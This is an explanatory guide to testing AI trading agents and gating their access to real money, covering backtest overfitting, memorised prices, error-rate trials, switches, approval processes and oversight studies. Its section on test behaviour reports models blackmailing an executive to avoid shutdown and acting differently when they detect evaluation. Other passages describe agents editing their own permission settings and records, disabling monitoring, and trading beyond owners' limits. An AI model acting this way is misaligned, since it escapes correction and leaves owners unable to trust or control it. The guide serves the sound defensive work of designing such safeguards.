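After one year, the measured Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill is roughly a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of 100 independent draws averages about 2.5. After only three months, good and bad luck have had less time to cancel out, so the best of 100 averages about 5.

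Such numbers are easy to reach. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries four prompts with three memory settings, for 12 versions, and runs each five times. If the results were independent, the best of 12 would show a ratio of about 1.6 after a year, and the best of all 60 runs about 2.3. In practice the runs are partly correlated, which lowers these figures, but picking the best one still inflates the result.

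*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) proves that a fairly small number of attempts is enough to produce a backtest with high simulated performance, a problem it calls backtest overfitting. Investors therefore can't judge a backtest without knowing how many others came before it. The same applies to paper trading accounts. Alpaca lets customers reset theirs at any time, so a seller could restart after every bad month and show only the last attempt.

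The best-known test of whether backtests predict later results is *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016). It covered 888 strategies from Quantopian, a website where amateurs and professionals wrote trading programs, and compared each strategy's backtest with its results on later data that its author could not have used. The backtests covered 2010 to 2015 and the later data ran from June 2015 to February 2016, according to LeCompte's *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*. Individual backtest measures explained only 1–2% of the variation in later results, a correlation of about 0.1 to 0.14. For annual returns the correlation was negative.

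Overfitting is probably only part of the reason. Nine months is so short that luck would have hidden much of the link between backtests and later results even without overfitting. Whatever the cause, someone who chose strategies by their backtests would have gained almost nothing. A study of 215 strategies that investment banks had developed and promoted, summarised by Alpha Architect (2018), also found that performance fell by a median of 73% after the backtest ended.

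Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of AI trading agents and found none that corrected its results for the number of versions tried. Of the ten studies with real market prices and clear dates, eight had no continuous test lasting a year or more. They also cite an attempt to reproduce one well-known system, TradingAgents, in which trading costs reduced the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22. At 0.22, the owner would need about 83 years of returns to reach t = 2.

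### Past prices in the training data

Backtesting a language model raises a problem that older trading programs did not have. If the model was trained on text from 2022, that text may include which shares rose that year, so a backtest on 2022 partly tests what the model has memorised.

Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual price changes. For periods after the end of its training data, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could easily be chance.

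A model's memory of its training data can greatly inflate backtest results. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), *Profit Mirage* (2025) found that trading agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51–62% when the test moved past the end of their training data. Some of the fall may be due to different market conditions in the later period. The survey also cites a study that found only a modest effect when a model used news to predict the next day's returns.

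Hiding names and dates does not reliably stop a model from using what it remembers about the period being simulated. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026), researchers removed the dates from monthly summaries of the US economy and asked a model which month each one described. It named the exact month 81% of the time. The researchers found no sign that its forecasts drew on what it remembered, but *MemTrial* (2026) found that hiding dates from investment agents did not remove their advantage in periods before their training data ended.

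The safest solution is to test a model only on prices from after its training. Paper trading does this automatically. But the resulting record is short, and each new model shortens it further, because a model released this autumn may have been trained on prices from the spring.

### How agents have done in markets they could not remember

*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replays recorded prices, although it is often described as a live test. It covers 82 trading days from March to June 2025, after the models' training data ended. Each of 13 models started with $100,000 and could trade shares in 20 large US companies once a day. The results are averages of three runs per model. Buying equal amounts of all 20 shares and holding them returned 0.4%. Eight models did better, the best earning 2.5%, and GPT-5 earned 0.3%. The test charged no trading costs, so some of these small advantages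 might disappear in a real account.

The rankings also depended on the dates. In the tests, every model did worse than buying and holding in a falling market from January to April, and better in a rising market from May to August. GPT-OSS-120B went from last place to first between the two periods, so a customer who chose a model in April would have rejected the one that did best over the next four months.

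*AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on live prices. The models had to find their own news and decide what to buy without human help. From 1 October to 7 November 2025, three of the six beat a fund that follows the Nasdaq-100 share index, which gained 1.87%. None beat the index of large Shanghai shares. In a two-week test with cryptocurrencies, all six lost money, and only one lost less than the cryptocurrency index.

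The best US result was a 9.56% gain by the model MiniMax-M2. Its returns had an annual volatility of about 25%, which is roughly 8% over five weeks, so the gain was not much more than luck could produce.

Newer models have not clearly done better. Wang's 91 runs covered six models and three periods, including most of 2026. None showed a statistically significant profit beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investing styles would explain. In 2026 no model averaged a return above 8.1%, whereas a simple trend-following rule made 19.0%. Wang's models were small and mid-size, but *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of the strongest. Each model developed a strategy for Chinese shares using data from 2022 and 2023, then had to use it unchanged for 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but no model beat an equal investment in every share, even though some models'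 training data probably included information about 2024.

The largest contest with real money was DX Terminal Pro, which Barton and colleagues' company ran for 21 days in early 2026. Customers put cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, and an AI agent in each account traded 12 "memecoins", speculative tokens with little or no use. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account ended with about half its money. The contest was unusually harsh, with a 2.3% fee on every trade and a rule that regularly eliminated the weakest token, so it is a poor guide to how an agent would do with ordinary shares.

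The same company's later platform is more informative because its simulator left out slippage, which made the agents' results look better. Even so, only 15% of the agents active in one week in August made money, compared with 53% of a sample of human traders on the real exchange. A loss in a simulator that leaves out costs is stronger evidence than a profit, because including those costs would only have made the loss bigger.

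These results do not prove that no agent can beat the market, because most of the tests are too short to detect a modest advantage. But none of them found an agent that reliably makes money, so a seller who claims to have one should have years of evidence.

### Whether an agent behaves differently in a test

A trial is only useful if the agent behaves the same way afterwards. Some AI models detect that they are in a test, and this may change how they behave.

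In 2025 Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", in which AI models worked as e-mail assistants at fictional companies. Some of them blackmailed an executive who planned to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 did this much more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was probably being tested. This suggests, but does not prove, that the belief caused the behaviour, because the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached.

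Newer models also recognise tests. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did. Forkast, a news site, reported that the evaluation group Apollo Research found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and lists evaluation awareness among the reasons.

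A paper account contains many clues that it is simulated. The connection may be called "Demo", the balance may be exactly $100,000, and every order may fill instantly. An agent that notices these clues might take more care because it thinks someone is grading it, or less because no money is at stake.

There is little evidence about whether trading agents behave differently when they think the money is real. Barton and colleagues studied agents trading with simulated and real money on the same platform, but analysed them as one group, and only six customers had used real money. The concern is reasonable but unproven for paper accounts. It probably matters more for rare, serious misbehaviour than for routine mistakes, since an agent that confuses dollars with shares is unlikely to do so only when it thinks the money is real.

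An owner can reduce the problem with little effort. She can give the paper account a neutral name and a realistic balance, and search the agent's written reasoning for words such as "demo" and "simulation". She can also run two copies of the agent, tell only one that the money is simulated, and compare the size and number of their orders. A dry run on her real account also helps. None of these steps guarantees that the agent will behave the same way with real money, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

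### What a trial can establish

Reliability is easier to measure than profit because an owner can check every order against her instructions without waiting to see how the market moves. For example, an order for ten times the right amount is a fault whether or not it makes a profit.

The paper trading that Barton and colleagues studied exposed many such faults. One agent made 31 of its 32 trades under instructions that its owner had deleted, and was still citing them three weeks later. Over 48 hours, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without the automatic exit orders meant to protect them. The agents also borrowed as heavily in volatile markets as in calm ones. An owner could have noticed any of these problems within days by reading the orders, although it would have taken years to learn whether the agent was profitable.

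Agents follow some rules well. When Wang added a sentence to a prompt telling the agent to keep 30% in cash in uncertain markets, the share of money it held in stocks fell by about 30 percentage points on average, and fell in all six comparisons. But on Barton and colleagues' platform, agents often traded far more frequently than the owner's setting allowed, because her written strategy seemed to call for it. An owner therefore has to test each rule that matters to her.

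#### How many clean transactions are enough

If an agent makes no errors in a trial, its true error rate could still be above zero. By the rule of three, if the agent makes no errors in n independent transactions, its error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

If the agent makes an error in a fraction p of its transactions, the chance of n clean transactions is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 transactions and an error rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The chance is even lower at higher error rates, so 300 clean transactions are good evidence that the rate is below about 1%. The owner needs about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

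If the agent makes one error in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%. If the owner then fixes the fault, she has a new version of the agent and should restart the count.

A 1% limit on the error rate may not be good enough. An agent that places ten orders a day could make about 25 errors in a year of 250 trading days. At the same rate, an agent that buys Ford shares once a month would make about three errors in 25 years, but it would also take 25 years to complete 300 purchases. Its owner would have to speed up the trial by giving it hundreds of varied, simulated purchase instructions.

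The most important assumption is that the orders are independent. Three hundred copies of the same order on one quiet afternoon are closer to one test than to 300. If errors clustered as strongly as returns did in Barton and colleagues' data, 300 orders would count as about 48 independent ones, and the limit would be about 6% instead of 1%.

The rule also applies only to the conditions tested in the trial. Lobstar Wilde could have sent 300 correct tips before the crash that erased its memory of its own balance. The owner should therefore cause such events on purpose. She can restart the agent halfway through a task, cut its connection just after it sends an order, add money to the account without telling it, and plant a false instruction in a document it will read. Each event needs its own count of trials, because 300 ordinary purchases don't test how the agent handles a restart.

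The error rate in a simulated trial does not measure how much an error would cost, so a trial without errors does not replace a limit on the size of each order.

The owner should use the broker's records to count errors. In one test by Barton and colleagues, 14.9% of tool calls failed even though the connection reported success. Their agents also reported income from funding, a regular payment between holders of some crypto futures, although the simulator never paid any.

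Faults in the set-up can be easier to find on the real account. Hartman, in *Debug Trading Strategies Without Risk*, recommends starting with transaction approval switched on at TradersPost, the company he works for. He says this can catch mistakes such as using a symbol the broker does not recognise or investing 10% of the account instead of 1%. A paper account with its own balance and list of symbols might not reveal either mistake. Some differences, such as real slippage, appear only once orders reach the market, which is one reason to start with a small live balance.

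### Evidence to ask for before opening the gate

An approver can ask for the following, whether the agent comes from a seller, a colleague or her own experiments:

- A description of the exact agent that will go live, including its model, prompt, tools and settings. The final trial should have used the same version throughout.
- A count of every version tried and every time someone reset the paper account, including the failures.
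- A definition of an error, written before the trial. It should cover at least the wrong asset, direction, amount or account, as well as repeated orders and broken rules.
- The broker's record of every order in the trial, next to the instruction behind it.
- At least 300 varied transactions without an error, spread over many days, or about 3,000 if an error rate of 1% would be too high.
- The results of deliberate faults, including a restart, a lost connection, a rejected order, a partly filled order, an unexpected deposit and a planted instruction.
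- A list of what the simulator leaves out, such as fees, slippage, borrowing costs and realistic liquidation, with a test order to confirm it.
- A dry run on the real account, to check that the agent reads the balance and holdings correctly and prepares orders of the right size.
- A search of the agent's reasoning for signs that it knew it was in a test.

If someone also cites profit as a reason to approve the agent, the approver should ask for returns after all costs, from dates after the model's training ended, alongside the returns of an index fund and a simple trading rule over the same period. The results should report real and simulated trades separately. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026), a company's report on its own agents, combines them, and only 18% of its trades used real orders. The approver can multiply the Sharpe ratio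 by the square root of the number of years. If the result is below 2, or if the seller picked the agent from many others, the profit is not a good reason to approve it.

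## How live access is kept closed until a person opens it

A gate has to keep the agent away from real money until the approver has judged the trial. An agent can lose or misread an instruction to wait, so a good gate works even if the agent ignores its whole prompt. The owner can build one with six measures: separate keys for the paper and live accounts, simulation as the default, a live switch that the agent cannot change, a named person who may change it, a record of each change, and software that stops trading when a setting is missing.

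### Separate keys for paper and live accounts

Alpaca gives each paper account its own API key and web address. As with NinjaTrader, the live account does not accept the paper key. The broker makes this check, so it still works if the owner's software has a fault.

Separate keys add almost no work for the owner. Alpaca uses the same order commands in its paper and live accounts, so she can move a tested agent to the live account without rewriting it. But nothing in an order shows which account it will reach. Alpaca's *Authentication* warns customers to connect to the right address to avoid running a practice program on a live account. Someone who only wants to experiment can open a paper-only account with an e-mail address and have no live key to use by mistake.

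Freqtrade, a free cryptocurrency trading program, can simulate trades on the user's computer with or without a real exchange key. If the user has entered a real key, a single true-or-false setting separates simulation from real trading. Freqtrade's *Configure the bot* therefore tells users to replace the key with an empty or fake value while they simulate. Going live then requires both entering a real key and changing the setting, so a user who does only one of these by accident won't place a real order.

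Owners often lose this protection when they return to testing. Suppose an owner trades live for a month, then switches back to simulation to try a new version of her agent. If she leaves the live key in place, one wrong setting lets the untested agent trade with her money. She should cancel the key at the exchange, because deleting it from one file leaves any other copies working. She can create a new key in a few minutes when she needs one.

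Each agent should have its own key. If a new agent uses the key of one that a person has already approved, it has live access that nobody decided to give it. That person also can't cut off one agent without cutting off the other, and the broker's records may not show which of them placed an order.

A dry run needs a credential for the real account. If the broker offers a key that can read but not trade, the owner should use it.

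### Simulation as the default

Freqtrade simulates trades unless the user changes a setting, and the simulation starts with 1,000 units of currency. This is called a "dry run" in Freqtrade, but it is paper trading in the sense used here. Alpaca's MCP server uses paper trading unless the owner changes the ALPACA_PAPER_TRADE setting from "true" to "false". An open-source library for trading at the US broker Fidelity, documented in *Safety*, blocks all orders by default. A person who types an order sees only a preview unless they add "--live" to the command.

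These defaults limit the harm from the most likely mistake, which is forgetting to change the setting. Someone who forgets to turn on live trading misses a few trades, but if it were on by default, she may lose money she never meant to risk.

A default applies only if nothing overrides it. In Freqtrade, the command line overrides environment variables (settings held by the operating system), which override the settings file. The file can therefore contain "dry_run: true" while the program trades with real money. Freqtrade's show-config command prints the combined settings. The guide to another open-source program, *trading mode*, tells users to restart after changing the mode and then check the log to see which mode is running. This takes less than a minute and is more reliable than rereading the file.

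Software updates can also change how a gate works. An older version of Alpaca's MCP server required customers to enter their live keys in both a server file and the AI program's settings. The current version takes all its settings from the AI program. If an owner updates the server and later edits the old file to return to simulation, the edit may have no effect, and her agent would keep trading with real money. NinjaTrader's testers lost a barrier for a different reason, the end of the simulated-only beta.

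An owner can protect herself by writing "simulation" into the settings, even where it is already the default. She should also turn off automatic updates and check the mode after each update she installs, though this delays security fixes until she has time to install them.

### A switch the agent cannot change

Many agents can edit files, and the setting that keeps them in simulation is often in a file. Alpha Oracle, an open-source trading system, has four modes, from simulated trades only to full autonomy. Its *Autonomy Modes* tells users to change the mode by editing one line of a settings file and restarting the program. Any software that can edit that file and restart the program can also change the mode.

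Alpaca's switch is in the settings of the AI program that runs the agent, next to the account keys. Alpaca's list of compatible programs includes Claude Code and Cursor, coding tools that routinely edit files. An agent running in either one might be able to change the switch from "true" to "false", but it would still need a live key. Keeping that key off the computer until the approver has decided therefore protects the account better than the switch does.

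The Fidelity library shows how a safeguard designed for people can fail with agents. When the library blocks an order, it prints an instruction to add "--live" to place it. This helps a person at a keyboard, but an agent that types its own commands also reads the instruction and may follow it. The library also has a server setting for live trading, which is a better place for the switch if the agent has no access to the server's settings.

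An agent can open its own gate without bad intentions. If its task is to buy shares and a setting blocks the purchase, it may treat the setting as a fault to fix. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

The simplest defence is to run the agent under a separate user account on the computer, one that can read the settings but not change them. Code can also protect a single field. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which an agent can revise its trading rules but not its own level of authorisation. Setting up a separate account takes perhaps an hour, but the owner then has to log in as herself for every change to the settings. To save time, she may be tempted to let the agent change them.

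A broker's sign-in page is usually a stronger gate than any file, because the agent doesn't know the password. But an agent that controls the owner's web browser might be able to press Approve for her if she is still signed in. A code sent to her phone would prevent this, unless the agent can read her messages.

### Who may open the gate

A private investor normally turns on live access herself. In a firm, several people may be able to change the setting, and each may assume that someone else has checked the agent. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, addresses this in its *Algorithm approval process*. The PRA expects each trading algorithm to have assigned owners who are accountable for its use and performance. Before approval, the trading desk, risk managers and other control staff should each sign off on the risks that concern them.

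The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. Most had formal sign-off procedures and introduced new algorithms cautiously, often with pilot trades first, according to a summary by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. At some firms, however, policies were out of date or it was unclear who was responsible for a process.

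Moulton (2025) reports in *October 2025 Financial Regulation Monthly Breakfast* that many of the firms required more than one approval before deployment. *Deployment Approvals*, published by the software company Stacc, sets a similar rule and requires the second approver to understand what is changing and accept the risk. A colleague who only confirms that the form is complete does not meet this standard.

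Padala's personal blog post *insider threat collusion resistance* describes a stricter system for trading software. Two engineers must authorise each release through separate logins, and the second cannot be the author of the code. The same rule covers changes to position limits and risk thresholds. Otherwise, one person could raise the agent's limit from $200 to $200,000 without changing its code.

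Requiring two people to open the gate means waiting until both are available, which could take minutes or a whole weekend. The safeguard also fails if they share a password, or if one can use a session the other left open. Firms should not require a second person to close the gate, because every minute of waiting could add to the loss. Alpha Oracle's *Full Autonomous Mode* follows this principle. Users have to move up one mode at a time, but they can switch to any lower mode immediately, without meeting any conditions. The Fidelity library similarly never blocks order cancellations.

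Someone who works alone can ask a friend to look at the evidence, or wait a day between deciding to open the gate and opening it. A day's wait would have given Lobstar Wilde's developer time to think about a transfer limit, though it would not have revealed the fault in the AI's memory.

### A record of the change

Each time someone opens or closes the gate, the record should show who did it and when, the old and new settings, the agent's exact version, and the evidence the approver relied on. Recording this takes a few minutes and lets the owner check, after a loss, whether the agent that lost the money was the version she approved.

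Editing a settings file by hand may leave no record except the time of the last change. Version control solves this by storing every past version of the file with a date and an author. The record must also be kept somewhere the agent cannot write to, such as a different computer, because agents sometimes alter their own records.

A record of intended changes can differ from what is running, as it would have for Knight Capital's eighth server. The log entry should therefore include the mode that the program reported after it restarted.

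### Refusing to trade when a setting is missing

Settings can go missing when someone misspells a name, moves a file or restarts a server without its usual configuration. When this happens, a program that "fails closed" stops trading, while one that "fails open" keeps trading without the missing limit.

Alpha Oracle's *Risk Management Module* describes a system that fails closed in several ways. One check limits how often the account buys and sells the same shares in a day. If the program can't reach the database that holds the count, it rejects the order. If a share's purchase date is unknown, the program applies the stricter assumption that it was bought today. A separate rule halts trading when market data is more than five minutes old.

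The same manual shows how an owner can turn these protections off by accident. Environment variables can override both the mode and the limits, and one of the manual's examples disables the same-day check, with a warning to use it only for testing. An owner who forgets to remove that override will have a live agent running without the check. The software won't treat this as an error, because the setting is present and readable.

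Failing closed also has a drawback, because the agent can't sell if the database goes down while prices are falling. The owner needs a way to sell that doesn't depend on the agent's software, such as the broker's own app, and she should test it in advance.

### A worked example: FinAgent and Robinhood

FinAgent Orchestration combines several of these measures. Its dry runs use the owner's real Robinhood account, so it can't rely on separate keys. The same connection reads her holdings and later sends orders, so two switches in the software have to keep it from trading during a dry run.

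To connect the account, the owner signs in at Robinhood and approves access. Robinhood then sends her browser back to a FinAgent page that can't verify who she is, so the page stores no credentials. It passes on a single-use code that expires after 10 minutes, and FinAgent completes the connection only if she is signed in to the FinAgent account that started the connection. This prevents someone from attaching her brokerage account to another person's login. FinAgent encrypts the stored credentials, and if its encryption key is missing, it does not read or save any.

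The first switch is a tick box for each agent, labelled "Enable live trading for this agent". An owner with five agents can therefore connect her brokerage account without giving all five access to it. The second switch is a server setting called ROBINHOOD_EXECUTE. It stays off unless it is set to "true", so a missing or misspelled value leaves it off. The website has no button for it, so whoever runs the server has to turn it on in the configuration.

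#### What happens in a run

Suppose the owner has ticked the box but the server setting is off. She clicks Run Live, and the software goes through these steps:

1. It reads her real portfolio and the money available to spend.
2. It gets prices for the 30 shares in the Dow Jones index and anything else she holds.
3. It gives this information to the AI model and asks for orders.
4. It applies its risk limits, which reject some orders and shrink others.
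5. It has Robinhood review each remaining order.
6. It records each of these orders as "skipped" and reports "Live review completed (execute off)".

If the server setting is on, the first five steps are the same, but the sixth sends the orders to the market. The rehearsal therefore tests nearly everything except whether the orders fill and at what price.

This design can lead to real trades by accident, because the owner must tick the "live trading" box and click the same Run Live button for both rehearsals and real trading. If the operator of a shared server turns execution on, everyone who ticked the box to rehearse has an agent that can trade. Someone who has clicked Run Live 20 times without consequences could place real orders the next time. The operator should warn users and ask them to untick their boxes before turning execution on.

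People who start runs through FinAgent's API can add "dry_run: true" to each request to force a rehearsal, even if the server allows execution. Sending "dry_run: false" does not force a live run, because the server setting still decides.

Having two switches also doesn't guarantee that two people approve live access. On a shared server, the operator controls one switch and the agent's owner controls the other, but someone who runs their own server controls both.

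#### The $25 cap

FinAgent limits each order to $25 unless the server's operator chooses another amount. It divides this cap by the share price to get the maximum quantity, so it cuts an agent's order for 100 shares at $50 to half a share at most. It rounds the quantity down and rejects the order if the result is below the minimum.

If the software can't get a usable price for a share, it rejects the order, because it can't check whether the order is within the cap. Without this rule, a failed price feed would disable the cap.

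The operator may also enter the cap incorrectly. If the value is zero, negative or unreadable, the software uses $25 instead of removing the cap. This is sensible, but the software still accepts a valid number typed by mistake, such as 2500 instead of 250. An operator who wants a $10 cap but enters it in an unreadable form gets a $25 cap, which is higher than intended but still small.

The $25 cap applies to each order, and FinAgent's guide lists no limit on the total. An agent that bought $25 of each of the 30 Dow stocks would spend $750 in a single run. The cap also covers sales, so selling a $2,000 holding through the agent would take at least 80 orders. Selling it in Robinhood's own app would be faster.

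Shrinking an order can also hide a mistake. If the agent tries to spend $2,000 when its owner wanted $20, the account shows only a $25 purchase, which doesn't look like a serious error. FinAgent's results list what the agent proposed as well as what it submitted, and the owner should read the proposals.

### Starting again instead of switching

To take a paper-trading strategy live, a Coinrule customer has to create a new strategy, according to Coinrule's *Switching to live*. Coinrule has no button that converts the existing one. The customer submits the same description again or reuses the program that Coinrule generated from it, selects a live exchange account, enters the amount of real money to use, and launches the new strategy.

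This probably takes a few minutes per strategy, and live trading requires a paid plan and credits to cover execution. If she keeps the paper version running for comparison, it uses a second agent slot. The live strategy's record of profits and losses starts from zero, which is inconvenient but keeps simulated profits out of the live results. Freqtrade similarly recommends a new database when going live, so that the program doesn't mix up simulated trades with real ones.

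The main risk at Coinrule is that if a customer submits the description of her strategy again, the software may generate a slightly different program from the one she tested. She should reuse the tested program for live trading.

Alpha Oracle requires users to meet set conditions before it gives the software more autonomy. To move from approving every trade to letting the software place orders of up to $10,000 by itself, a user needs at least 30 days in the current mode, a Sharpe ratio of at least 0.5 and a loss of no more than 10% from the account's peak. Full autonomy requires another 90 days and the same performance thresholds. The user must also have tested the emergency stops, confirmed within the past day that the AI can't reach the broker directly, and included the words "FULL_AUTONOMOUS" in the request.

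These conditions are less strict than they look. An agent with no skill would achieve a Sharpe ratio of at least 0.5 about 44% of the time over 30 days (a t-statistic of about 0.14) and about 40% of the time over 90 days. The required phrase prevents an accidental click from opening live access, but a program can include the phrase as easily as a person can.

The conditions also come after the most important step, the move from simulated trades to real trades that the user approves one by one. That move requires only that the system is working properly and has no emergency stop in force. Alpha Oracle recommends one to two weeks in simulation first but sets no minimum. None of the conditions appear in the instructions for changing modes by editing the settings file, so a user may be able to skip the 90-day wait by changing one line.

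### When the agent changes

If the owner changes the model after approving the agent, the live key still works and the switch is still on, so the new agent has live access without having been approved.

The PRA's *Testing and deployment* treats any variation of an algorithm as a new algorithm that needs its own tests and approval. The PRA expects people who did not develop the code to run the tests and document important differences between the test system and the real one.

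Software could also close the gate automatically. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a system that links each permission to the evidence behind it. In its trading example, someone replaces a well-tested model with a less-tested one. The system detects the change, finds that the old test results no longer apply, and withdraws permission to place orders. The agent can still analyse shares and make recommendations. Another trader could set a different rule, such as returning to paper trading or requiring human approval for each order.

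The drawback is that every change of model interrupts trading, perhaps while the agent holds shares it needs to sell. The owner should decide in advance who will manage those holdings while the new model is on trial.

### Testing that the gate is closed

An owner can check most of these protections in under an hour, and should do so before the trial begins and after every software update. For the first test, she can use an order to buy one share far below the market price, which is very unlikely to fill even if it reaches the live account, and cancel it afterwards.

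| Test | Safe result | What any other result means |
|---|---|---|
| Send the order to the live account with the agent's own key | The broker rejects it | The agent already has live access |
| Delete the setting that selects simulation, then restart | The program simulates or does not start | Real trading is the default |
| Misspell the value of that setting, then restart | The program simulates or does not start | A typing error could open the gate |
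| Tell the agent to change the setting | The computer denies it permission | The agent can open its own gate |
| Enter a word instead of a number as the order cap, then place a large paper order | The program rejects the order or applies a low cap | A typing error could remove the cap |
| Disconnect the database that holds the limits, then place a paper order | The program rejects the order | The agent could trade without limits during a fault |

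## What the approver sees and how often approvers catch errors

An authorisation gate protects an account only if the approver can tell whether the agent is ready for live access. Approvers rarely have time to read every order from a long trial, so they depend on what the approval request contains. In experiments, people supervising AI agents often approved actions that broke the rules, sometimes when the evidence was on their screen.

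### What an approval request should contain

An approver needs to know which account the agent will use, how much money it can lose, what it may do, when its access ends, how it performed in the trial and what has changed since. The table gives examples of vague answers and useful ones for an invented agent that trades shares in large US companies.

| Question | Vague answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
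| Which account? | "Brokerage account" | The live account ending in 4471, which holds only the agent's money |
| How much money? | "Small orders" | $2,000 in total and at most $200 per order, with no borrowing |
| Which actions? | "Trading" | Buying and selling 20 named shares, with no options, withdrawals or transfers |
| Until when? | "Until revoked" | 31 March 2027, when the owner will cancel the key |
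| What did the trial show? | "It performed well" | 412 orders in 11 weeks, with one wrong amount; no errors in the 316 orders since the fix |
| What has changed since? | "Minor updates" | Same model and prompt, but a new version of the broker's connection that nobody has tested |

The last row is a reason to wait. An approver who read only "minor updates" would probably not have asked what they were.

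A broker's consent screen covers only some of these questions. At NinjaTrader, for example, customers have to gather the trial results themselves. They also have to set their own end date, because the connection can keep renewing automatically.

The request should also explain what the approver can undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. For a trading agent, the prompt would show that the approver could disconnect the agent but not reverse its past trades.

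The trial figures should come from the broker's records, not the agent's summary. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that the system that did the work may also write the explanation people use to judge it.

#### How much the contents matter

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how the contents of a request affect people's decisions. They asked 80 volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 requests from a simulated office agent. Half of the requests broke a rule the user had set.

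Many of the violations were visible only in the agent's earlier steps. In one example, a user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine.

An approver can miss a problem with a trade when the prompt leaves out what the account already holds. Suppose an owner wants to hold no more than $1,000 of Ford shares, and her account already holds $900. If the agent requests approval to buy $200 more, a prompt that shows only "Buy $200 of Ford" doesn't show her that the purchase would exceed her limit.

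Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request:

| What the request showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact details, the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
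| The same facts, plus a sentence that connects them | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The connecting sentence, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", may have helped further, but with 20 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. When violations depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests both with and without the sentence.

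Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the bad requests. Real approvers might do worse, because far fewer than half of requests are normally bad and people may stop expecting bad ones.

Software can do some of this work without a person, such as adding $200 to $900 and comparing the result with $1,000. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that tracked where each file came from and blocked suspicious actions. With one agent, it cut harmful attacks from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. An approver can then spend her time on questions that code can't settle, such as whether the trial was realistic.

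A tidier summary can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. People who missed an error with the new display were more confident in the agent than those who used the old one. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

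In the first of these studies, one participant ordered a pizza and two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. The participant would have seen the mistake by looking in the cart.

### AllPath: an agent that revised its own trading rules

AllPath provides an unusually detailed record of a person approving a trading agent's decisions. The system trades in a paper account. Zhang built it, has run it since August 2026 and was the only person who approved its changes.

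Each of its strategies is a text file with a reason for holding a share and the rules for buying and selling it. Ordinary code, with no AI model, compares the rules with current prices every 15 to 60 minutes. After the market closes, an AI model (Claude Opus 5 during the study) reviews the day and can propose changes to the files. The model has no tool for placing orders during this review.

#### The fields the agent can't change

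Each file also has an authorisation field. When a rule's conditions are met, this field determines whether the program notifies the operator, prepares an order for approval or sends the order itself within the risk limits. If the agent could edit the field, it could give itself permission to trade without approval while appearing to make a routine update. The code therefore rejects any proposal from the agent that changes it.

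A second field, status, is frozen for a similar reason. The program monitors only active strategies, so an agent that deactivated one would also switch off its stop-loss, the rule that sells a share if its price falls too far.

These frozen fields keep the agent from extending its own authority, but it can still add a bad rule to a strategy that can already trade automatically, and the program will follow that rule.

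#### Two and a half weeks with approval

From 11 to 27 August, every change from the nightly review needed the operator's approval. The agent proposed six changes, and the operator approved four and rejected two.

The first proposal fixed a serious mistake. A strategy for Nvidia shares recorded its target as a decimal, so 0.2 meant 20% of the account, but its limits on further purchases were written as percentages, such as "less than 12". Since the whole account counted as 1, the holding was always below 12 and the limits never blocked a purchase. The agent noticed this and proposed limits of 0.16 and 0.2, which the operator approved.

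The agent made the two rejected proposals after chip shares had risen. Its existing rules were to buy when prices dipped, but the shares were now far above the prices at which those rules allowed it to buy. It proposed buying closer to the current price, and in one case also raising the limit on the size of the holding. The operator thought the chip industry was cyclical and prices would come back down, so the right response was to wait.

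The operator disagreed with the agent about the market, based on a belief that appeared nowhere in the proposals. The proposals contained no formatting mistake or broken rule for the code to catch, so a person can contribute something the code can't. This does not show that the rejections were correct. Zhang does not report the account's returns, and a few weeks of returns would not have settled the question.

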